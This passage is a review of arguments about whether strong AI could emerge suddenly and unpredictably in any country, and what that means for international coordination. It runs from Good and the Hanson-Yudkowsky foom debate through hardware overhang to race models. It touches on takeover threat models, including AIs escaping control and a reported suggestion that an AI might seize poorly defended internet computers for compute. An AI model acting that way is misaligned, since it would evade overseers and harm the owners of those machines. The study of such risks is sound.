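# Whether strong AI could emerge unexpectedly in any country, and what that means for coordinated governance

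## What the claim says and what it takes to build a leading AI system

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies in several countries are trying to build it. Some researchers and security analysts think one of them could succeed abruptly, at a time and place that nobody outside the project foresaw. They conclude that governments should agree internationally on how to handle such a breakthrough before it happens, because it could come in any of several countries and its effects would spread beyond that country. Versions of this argument go back to 1965. Many practical policy decisions depend on whether it is right, including who would need to sign a treaty on advanced AI and whether monitoring a few dozen large data centres would be enough.

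One version of the claim reached the US Senate in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). Mitre, who works on global risks at RAND, an American policy research institute, asked what the US government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Mitre also warned of "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" and wanted plans ready in case China sprang a technological surprise. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes closer to the full argument. Bengio thinks that vastly superhuman AI might follow human-level AI within months, and that AI systems beyond human control "could emerge anywhere". Bengio also thinks that nobody knows the timeline, and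 that work on treaties should start now because they take so long to make.

### The terms

"Strong AI" has another meaning in philosophy. John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, for the thesis, which he rejected, that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things. A machine that outperformed every living scientist but understood nothing would not be strong AI in Searle's sense, but it would be for a government, which has to deal with what the machine can do.

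Policy writers more often say "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they define it differently. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Bengio's definition requires only human-level ability across a broad range of skills. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers believe AGI is already here, and by the lower standard that is no longer an eccentric opinion. The claim that strong AI could "emerge suddenly" is therefore unclear without a stated definition. Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, when AI far exceeds the best people in virtually every domain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in almost the same way.

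The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, also defines it by capability. It sets no threshold of computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A training run is the computation that produces a model's parameters, or "weights", which are a very long list of numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A model whose developer publishes the weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it, and the developer can never recall it.

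Algorithmic progress means finding methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute, a developer with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 100,000. Everyone else who learns the method gets the same tenfold gain, including the developer who already has 100,000 chips.

### Four claims in one

The argument about an unexpected breakthrough contains four separate claims:

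- Suddenness: capability crosses an important threshold faster than governments can respond.
- Spread: more than one country could be the place.
- Unpredictability: outsiders cannot tell where it will happen, or when.
- Coordination: governments must therefore arrange broad international cooperation, and arrange it beforehand.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose that only one laboratory has enough chips, that everyone knows where it is, and that inspectors from thirty countries work there. If its model went from helping researchers to outperforming all of them in five weeks, the change would be very sudden, but it would happen in a single, known place. Or suppose that laboratories in twelve countries publish their results every quarter, and that their models gradually surpass human experts, field by field, over fifteen years. Many countries would then have strong AI,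 but none would have developed it suddenly. Governments might still want to cooperate, but they could build the arrangements as they went along.

Secrecy also affects whether outsiders can predict where and when a breakthrough will come. If one government runs the only capable project and hides its progress, outsiders know where the breakthrough will come but not when. If three countries are close to success and all list their chip purchases in a public register, outsiders may be able to predict which will succeed first and in roughly which month.

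Even if the other three claims are true, the need for coordination may not follow. If strong AI required only one clever program and a gaming computer, it could arrive suddenly, anywhere and without warning, but for the same reason no inspector could find it. Governments might then do better to spend their money on protecting hospitals and power grids. Coordination could also be justified if the other three claims were false. The World Internet Conference argues for coordinated governance mainly on the ground that AI risks spread across platforms, sectors and borders, which would also be true of AI that arrived slowly in one well-known place.

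### What would count as evidence

Whether strong AI would emerge suddenly depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast institutions can respond, and Bengio gives an estimate of each. He describes an AI that is as good at AI research as the top handful of people in a laboratory. Training it takes tens of thousands of chips, but the developer can then run many copies in parallel, the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, which speed up work on its successor. This process, in which AI improves AI and capability grows rapidly, is usually called an intelligence explosion. Bengio reports that some experts expect it to lead from AGI to superintelligence in anywhere from a few months to a few years. The legal and institutional changes he wants could also take years, so at the slow end of that range the two speeds are similar and the change would hardly be sudden.

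A large jump across many kinds of task, well above the earlier trend and complete within a few months, would be evidence of sudden emergence, while steady gains that governments have time to test and absorb would count against it. Opinion leans towards speed. In a 2023 survey of AI experts reported by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the respondents gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Companies are also planning on AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the stock-market prospectus of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a business plan built around it. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. This is a good objection to sudden economic growth, but a weaker one to a sudden capacity for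 cyberattack, because cyberattacks don't require factories.

How quickly governments can respond matters as much as how quickly the technology advances. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A government with nobody to receive such reports can fall behind even when AI progress is fairly slow.

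On the question of spread, developers in two or more countries building models at or near the frontier would support the claim, and a widening lag would count against it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, complicates this evidence. It can transfer capability with little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international scientific assessment, some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward. A country that catches up this way has shown that it can follow quickly, but not that it could have got there first.

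Unpredictability is the easiest of the four to test in principle, because forecasters can name a developer and a date in advance and check them later. A breakthrough would support the claim if it came from a company no forecaster had named, or years earlier or later than the published forecasts. Repeated correct forecasts would count against it. Place and date need separate scores, because it is much easier to find out who owns 100,000 chips than to know when those chips will produce something new.

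Outsiders might be surprised by an AI advance either because its developers did not foresee it or because they kept it secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes new capabilities as sometimes emerging unpredictably, and treats a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Disclosure rules will not help if developers themselves do not know what their next model will do. But the report also finds that the public and policymakers know little about the systems that AI companies use only internally, and governments could reduce surprises of this kind by demanding information.

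The case for coordination is an inference, so it needs a different kind of evidence, showing that an arrangement made in advance would work better than national measures or whatever governments improvise afterwards. Bengio's case for starting early rests on verification, meaning ways for parties to check that the others are keeping an agreement. Nuclear treaties became possible once such methods existed, and in his judgement no reliable ones existed for AI. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, governments would prepare before anyone signs by locating the world's AI chips, identifying data centres that are not public, and tracing smuggling routes. If they could do that and then catch a violation, the case for coordination would be much stronger. It would be weaker if talks collapsed or signatories cheated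 without detection.

One can consistently accept the first three claims and reject this one. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts from the premise that AI's exact path can't be known, then weighs competing strategies for policymakers without treating a treaty as the automatic conclusion. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) challenges the claim more directly, arguing that a durable global regime may not be possible, so American effort should go first into domestic rules. One reason it gives is that openings for international cooperation may be brief, and a country with working rules of its own is better placed to use them.

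### What a leading developer needs

Building a leading model takes chips, electricity, staff, data and money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. People must first collect, clean and filter this data. A later stage, which adapts the model to particular uses, needs less compute but a lot of skilled labour. Anthropic (2026) announced agreements in May for up to five gigawatts of electrical capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. According to an analyst's estimate quoted by Techopedia, a smaller deal with SpaceX covered more than 300 megawatts and around 220,000 chips.

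The cost is harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites the company's prospectus as showing that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but that sum also pays for serving customers. Forlini puts Anthropic's future commitments at $542–567 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven contracts to $630 billion, 70% of which cannot be cancelled, and Mowshowitz arrives at roughly $800 billion, so the total evidently depends on what one counts. Most national governments could not afford any of these totals. Until recently Anthropic rented nearly all of this capacity, and its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. A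 newcomer could therefore avoid building a data centre, but only if a supplier were willing to rent it an enormous one. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, and in its prospectus Anthropic warns investors that they could put their own needs first.

### Any country at all, or any of several

These requirements bear on the phrase "it could happen in any country", which people use loosely. It may mean literally any country, including one with no large data centre or notable AI company, or it may mean any of several leading countries, which is a much weaker claim.

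Taken literally, the claim that any country could build the first strong AI looks wrong today. It would require algorithmic progress that made most of the chips, power and money unnecessary, and that the countries with the most chips had not exploited first. There are some signs of movement in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that distillation and methods for spreading a training run over several sites have made many projects less dependent on large central facilities, but this does not establish that frontier projects are less dependent on them.

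The literal reading is more plausible if the question is where a dangerous system could appear, regardless of who built it first, because models can be copied across borders. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and a country can run such a model without being able to train one. Bengio uses "anywhere" in this sense, since he is writing about systems that escape control through carelessness or malice, and the same paper describes control of the technology as "extraordinarily concentrated".

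The weaker reading is easier to defend, though "several" may mean only a few countries. Mitre refers to leading laboratories in the United States, China and the rest of the world, while Rendall and colleagues analyse a contest between the United States and China. Rented compute makes it harder to say where a system emerged, because a company based in one country can train its model on chips in another, and either country could then count as the place of origin.

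Each reading calls for a different agreement. If only a handful of countries could produce the first strong AI, their governments could agree to inspect one another's largest data centres, and other countries would mainly need a reliable warning. If any country could produce it, the agreement would need nearly universal membership and a way to detect projects that use very little hardware, which the chip-tracking proposals do not offer.

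## The early argument that any small team could get there first (1965–2012)

The literal version of the claim, that almost any country could build the first strong AI, dates from a time when nobody knew how to build it. Between 1965 and 2012 there were no frontier models to measure, so writers reasoned from general principles about what happens when an intelligence works on improving itself. They mostly asked whether one project could get ahead of all the others and said little about countries. But if a few programmers with one good idea could build strong AI, then almost any country could too.

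### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

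Good's argument has a gap because its premises are consistent with both runaway growth and a plateau. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% better than itself, capability doubles every seven or eight generations for as long as the process runs. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability levels off about 21% above where it started. The premises also leave out how long a generation takes and how far the second project would be behind the first. If a generation takes a year and the runner-up is a week behind, it hardly matters who was first.

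In *The coming technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted intelligence greater than human within thirty years, or by 2023. Three of the four routes he described depended largely on better computer hardware, so he based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. Anyone could follow that trend, so on Vinge's view people could predict roughly when superhuman intelligence would arrive, even if they couldn't predict where. He considered its arrival an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but he thought people could still choose the initial conditions. If he was right, a treaty to prevent superhuman AI would fail, but a treaty about how to build it might still do some good.

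### Yudkowsky's case for one project

Neither Good's argument nor Vinge's forecast settled whether the explosion would happen inside one laboratory or across the whole economy. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and later exchanges.

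Yudkowsky expected that within weeks or hours, a single AI could become so much smarter than anything else that it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. The debaters called this "foom". He said most critics objected that it would not be fast. Hanson objected that it would not be local (confined to one project).

Yudkowsky's argument for speed starts with an ordinary programming task. Someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. Because the AI uses such an algorithm itself, it can install any improvement it finds and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Human scientists have improved their methods and tools, but they have never been able to upgrade their own brains in this way.

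One of his models shows why he expected the change to be abrupt. Let P be the computing power available to a civilisation. While human researchers improve the computers, P grows exponentially, dP/dt = P. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, they also think faster as P rises, so dP/dt = P × P. Starting from P = 1, the solution is P = 1/(1 − t). (Yudkowsky wrote the same curve in logarithms.) An observer at t = 0.5 would have seen computing power only double. It has grown tenfold by t = 0.9 and a hundredfold by t = 0.99, and at t = 1 the formula has no finite value.

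Yudkowsky did not take the infinity literally, and he doubted that any equation could predict the real path, because unforeseen jumps and bottlenecks would shape it. He relied more on an analogy with nuclear fission, in which a reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, but grows if it leads to 1.0006. He thought self-improvement would likewise either die out or accelerate rapidly, and that returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to produce a gentle rise. He wrote, "You can't count on warning, or time to react."

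None of this shows that the explosion would be local. The model with P describes a whole civilisation, and it would work equally well if ten thousand firms shared every improvement. Yudkowsky therefore needed a separate argument for locality, which he based on the differences between AI systems. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time will each form their own internal concept of it, and neither can simply give its concept to the other. Changes to an AI's own code would be even harder to sell to a system with a different design. So each project would keep its improvements to itself, along with the further gains they produced.

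He also expected insights to matter more in AI than in most technologies, which would make the gaps between projects larger. Even a very small lead might be enough. In a related scenario, where researchers are simulated brains running 10,000 times faster than living ones, a team fifty minutes ahead has almost a year of extra research.

Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it". Of his claims, this one bears most on geography because, if it were true, the world would already contain hundreds of millions of machines on which the breakthrough could happen.

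### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson answered with a historical case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better tools, then keep using those tools to build better ones still. He assembled a skilled team and did so, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. If a small group with the right insight can get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's group should have had a good chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

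Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop improved the tools but did not make the people using them any cleverer, so the comparison leaves out the step that is supposed to make AI different. That seems a fair answer about speed, but it does less to answer Hanson's point about where improvements come from, since an AI that redesigns itself may also need thousands of small discoveries made by other people.

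Hanson argued more generally that one competitor pulls away from the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early winners can use their winnings to win again. Gaps shrink when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need one another's products. He noted that farming and industry had produced much less lopsided outcomes than earlier transitions in the history of life, which he attributed mainly to leakier information. He expected AI to follow the same pattern. He considered the incompatible designs that Yudkowsky had seen at conferences typical of a young technology, and he expected commercial developers to converge on common standards because sharing would be profitable.

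The two men also disagreed about how much a single design idea can do. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's later description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture and applies it. In 2008, Hanson had estimated that to go from unimportant to stronger than the whole world, an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which takes over sixty doublings. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would improve it only about a millionfold.

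Yudkowsky disputed the target. He imagined some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, and further growth after that. Two to six orders of magnitude is about seven to twenty doublings, so Hanson's string of twenty insights would be enough for that stage. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out a local explosion. Whether one happens depends on how many powerful insights exist and how quickly one team could find them, and neither man had good evidence about that. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky still described the economics of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

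Later developments have been awkward for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed ways to avoid having to understand intelligence, including buying a supercomputer as powerful as a brain and running the best neural networks on it. Leading developers have since done something very similar, using far more chips and electricity than a small team could afford. Distillation has also made copying easier than he expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he admired Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts entered by hand. Models that learned mainly from enormous quantities of raw text have made that judgement look wrong. He was closer to right when he said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity has already written and worked out.

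### Place and warning time

If Yudkowsky was right, strong AI would emerge wherever somebody first had the decisive insight, and outsiders could not know in advance who that would be. Size and wealth would be poor guides. Outsiders might also get no useful warning, since the AI could look weak until shortly before it became unstoppable. Yudkowsky wanted the first such AI to be built by people who understood it well enough to guarantee its values, and did not conclude that governments should negotiate.

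In Hanson's view, where strong AI is developed matters less. If improvements flow between thousands of firms, strong AI emerges across a trading network, and the countries best connected to that network get it at roughly the same time. He still thought the change could be quick. Based on past changes in economic growth, he thought the world should watch for a transition, lasting several years, to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. Most legislatures would find that sudden, but people everywhere could see it happening. The safeguards he proposed were therefore ordinary ones. Developers would carry insurance against the harm their systems might do, exchange shares so that losers gained something from a rival's success, and share some information.

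The speed of an intelligence explosion does not by itself determine how much warning the world would get, as a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson shows. Yudkowsky said his argument would survive if the explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

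### Hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, connected the abruptness of a breakthrough to its date. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, which later published the debate under a new name, and Anders Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford. They began with a popular forecast that computers as powerful as the human brain would be cheap within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades of that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

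The weak step in the argument is the move from cheap hardware to software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarised the evidence the day after Sandberg and Shulman presented the paper in Munich. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Better hardware had helped a lot in some fields, such as chess and computer vision, but better software often produced bigger jumps. Sandberg suspected that the ideas had to come one after another. Ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, because important inventions are rare and each experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next.

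What happens after the breakthrough then depends on whether the missing ingredient was hardware or software. If it was hardware, programmers have been waiting for a big enough computer, and the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. Little computing power is left for further copies, so the explosion can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If it was software, hardware has kept improving for years after it was good enough. Once the software works, a large stock of computing power is already available, and its owners can immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang".

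Suppose, for illustration, that running one human-level AI requires $100 million of hardware in year 0, and that the price halves every two years.

In the hardware-limited case, the software already exists in year 0, when a project with $100 million can run one copy. The same sum buys enough hardware for two copies in year 2, 32 in year 10 and 1,024 in year 20. Rivals and governments have two decades to watch this happen, and at first they need to watch only the few organisations that can spend $100 million.

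In the software-limited case, nobody finds the idea until year 20. By then the price of computing power has halved ten times, so $100 million of hardware runs 1,024 copies on the first day. A single copy needs about $98,000 of hardware, which a small company or university department could afford. The delay makes the breakthrough more abrupt and greatly increases the number of places where it could occur.

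Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gentle intelligence explosion, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion. A long run of disappointing results in AI research would therefore not be reassuring, because the overhang of unused computing power would keep growing.

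During the debate, Hanson, the most prominent opponent of the local explosion, also conceded that one could happen through brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Hanson wrote that if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages, that group could gain enormous wealth.

Making many copies of an AI would not necessarily produce an explosion, though. If ten thousand researchers cannot do in a tenth of the time what a thousand can do, then 1,024 copies of an AI researcher will not work 1,024 times as fast as one. The bottleneck that delayed the breakthrough would also delay the progress that followed. Salamon (2011) partly answered this by listing speed separately from copying. Unlike a human brain, a program can run on faster hardware, which would let it work through a sequence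 of ideas sooner. Experiments that depend on the outside world would still take just as long.

The overhang may also belong to someone other than the person who has the idea. A team with $98,000 could run one copy, while a company with a thousand times as much hardware that learned the secret a day later could run a thousand. To win, the small team would have to keep its secret while it acquired more computing power. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI might get this power by renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet. Either way, the idea could come from one country and most of the hardware from others.

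Today's large developers look more like the hardware-limited case, since they spend nearly all the money they can raise on chips and still want more. But Shulman and Sandberg's contrast depends on the cost of running an AI, and the chips that train a modern model can also run a great many copies of it, as in Bengio's example of the automated researchers. The jump could therefore be sharp even if software did not lag behind hardware, but it would start in one of the few places with enough chips for the training run.

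### What it meant for states

Shulman had brought governments into the discussion in 2008, when he contributed guest posts to the debate. In comments that Hanson quoted, he said he very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave a firm with such a lead in private hands. He thought a leading state that could keep its digital workforce loyal could disarm the world's dictatorships.

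Hanson thought this way of talking was itself dangerous. People can describe any new technology as a decisive battle, and a "total war" exists as soon as a substantial group believes in it. He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first. This is a serious problem for anyone warning governments about a sudden breakthrough, because a government that believes the warning may try to get there first. But he also said that if most AI researchers came to agree with Yudkowsky, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. This left open whether a shared fear would lead to a race or a treaty.

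*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) was probably the first paper devoted to the question. Shulman started from the prediction of an intelligence explosion too rapid for extensive human deliberation or supervision. Several authors had therefore called for regulation to slow the field down and allow more time to make intelligent machines safe and broadly beneficial. Such regulation needs verification, as arms control does, because a country that slows only its own researchers gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) returned to arms races, and formal models followed.

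By 2010 Sandberg was arguing that, if software is the bottleneck, it might be important to have institutions ready in advance for an unexpected late breakthrough, including researchers who recognise the risk and incentives that limit arms races and the spread of the technology. But he also saw that most groups would not be expecting the breakthrough, almost by definition, and that few would pay for years to maintain extensive protection against something that seemed unlikely.

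His reasoning also implies a problem for the regulation that Shulman had discussed. An agreement that slowed AI research but not chip production would make the overhang bigger, and the eventual breakthrough more abrupt and open to more countries. To avoid that, the agreement would have to restrain hardware as well. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips, but asked who would want to do it. He also considered speeding up brain emulation so that the breakthrough came while computing power was still scarce.

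## Models of a race in which rivals cannot see each other (2013–2016)

Yudkowsky and Hanson never settled how large a lead one AI project could gain, or what governments would do if they believed such a lead was possible. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took up the first question in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He and two colleagues had already addressed the second in a short mathematical paper, written in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. Much of the later debate about whether rival states should disclose their progress to each other goes back to that paper.

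### From a lead in time to a lead in power

Bostrom asked whether a single project could decide the future for everyone. It could if it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let it dominate the world. Whether a project gains one depends mainly on how long the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence lasts, and on how far behind the runner-up is when the takeoff starts.

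Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If AI capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% more capable, a gap that a rival might close by working harder. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

Bostrom tabulated past technology races, including those for bombs and spacecraft, to see how large leads usually are. The leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's guide to the chapter. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb just over four years after the United States did. Its first thermonuclear test came nine months after the American one, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.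 If leads in AI are similar, a takeoff lasting days or weeks would probably finish before the second project had begun its own. A takeoff lasting decades would give several projects time to catch up, and one lasting a few months could go either way.

A rival may be too late even if it starts its takeoff before the leader finishes, because accelerating growth widens small gaps. On the curve Yudkowsky used, P = 1/(1 − t), a follower who is 0.05 time units behind starts with 95% of the leader's capability. When the leader reaches 100, the follower is at about 17. One member of the reading group asked why a government that could read the leader's code wouldn't just run it. Another replied that the government might first need time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its hardware.

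The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a guest section for Katja Grace's guide, doubted that small groups could win in this way. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition, partly because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and even then, he added in the discussion, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano's figures suggest that this would be hard too, since a thousandfold gain would still leave the team with fewer resources than the world's militaries. Christiano's argument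 applies much less to large developers, because one that already spends tens of billions of dollars a year would need a far smaller jump.

Bostrom expected large powers to monitor AI projects, or take them over, if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. They could easily watch a very large project but would struggle to trace a small one whose founders had planned to keep it secret from the start. They might also fail to recognise the danger of projects they could see, for instance if firms and academics disputed that their research was dangerous. A government that appeared uninterested might be pretending. He pointed out that it is easier to nationalise the most successful project, which hires well-known people and sends them to conferences, than to ban every project, including small, hidden ones. One reader in the group noted that a worried government will therefore, unfortunately, find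 it easier to race than to prohibit the research.

### The Soviet atomic test of August 1949

The Soviet bomb is a good test of how well one state can follow another's secret project, because American intelligence knew which country to watch. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that a Soviet test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" but that the most probable date was mid-1953. A year later, an assessment by several agencies reached the same conclusion. The Soviet Union tested its bomb six weeks after that, on 29 August 1949, nearly four years before the analysts' most probable date.

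Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the episode, describes how the United States found out. In 1947 the army had assigned its air force to detect foreign nuclear activity, and by the spring of 1949 an interim network was operating routinely. On 3 September a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive debris, and a Geiger counter picked up traces on them. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The air force sent up more flights, the British sampled the air north of Scotland, and the US navy analysed rainwater secretly collected in Alaska and Washington. From the debris, scientists worked out that the bomb had used plutonium and exploded in the last days of August.

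On 9 September Hillenkoetter reported "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific to Truman, in a document that Foreign Policy later highlighted. On 20 September the CIA's own estimates office, still unaware of the explosion, repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the explosion publicly three days later.

Soviet secrecy only partly explains the mistake. The CIA's agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making distilled metallic calcium, which is needed to separate uranium metal from ore, but the estimates office did not take this into account. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes an office that had cut itself off from almost the entire defence and foreign policy establishment. The analysts also didn't know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the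 American wartime bomb programme. According to Burr, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

The parallel with AI is closest in forecasting. A rival may be much nearer to success than the best estimate suggests, especially if it's stealing the leader's work, and a government may hold the clues without putting them together. But the United States recovered from its bad forecast because an atomic explosion in the open air scatters debris across an ocean, and training a model produces no comparable evidence. Investigators can spot a large data centre by satellite and trace its electricity supply, but they learn how big the project is and very little about what its latest model can do. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about which is ahead.

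The other difference is time. Truman made his announcement 25 days after the test, and the delay did no serious harm because a successful test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal. More than two years later it could still deliver very few bombs, and according to Burr, large-scale production began only in 1953. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a finished model onto every chip it owns. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, 25 days might be most of the time available.

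The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but did not gain control of the world. It never tried to use the bomb to do so, and people in the reading group disagreed about whether it could have succeeded. Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage, partly because people are averse to gambling with everything they have.

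The discovery did make the two countries compete harder. Stalin had kept the project secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work, and his reasoning was sound. In April 1950 an American policy report, NSC 68, called for massive military spending to offset the Soviet bomb. Having the bomb also emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion of the South. The leader in a race may well speed up when it discovers that a rival is close behind, and in AI that could mean taking less care.

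### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

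The winner then switches on its AI. With probability s the AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning safety adds at most one point to a team's score, which is a large gain if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

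Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but had no idea how hard AI would be. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if that value is more than 1, teams choose full safety.

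**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. It chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take greater risks than stronger ones.

With **public information**, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams. The leader now sets its precautions based only on its lead over the second team, Δ, choosing s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

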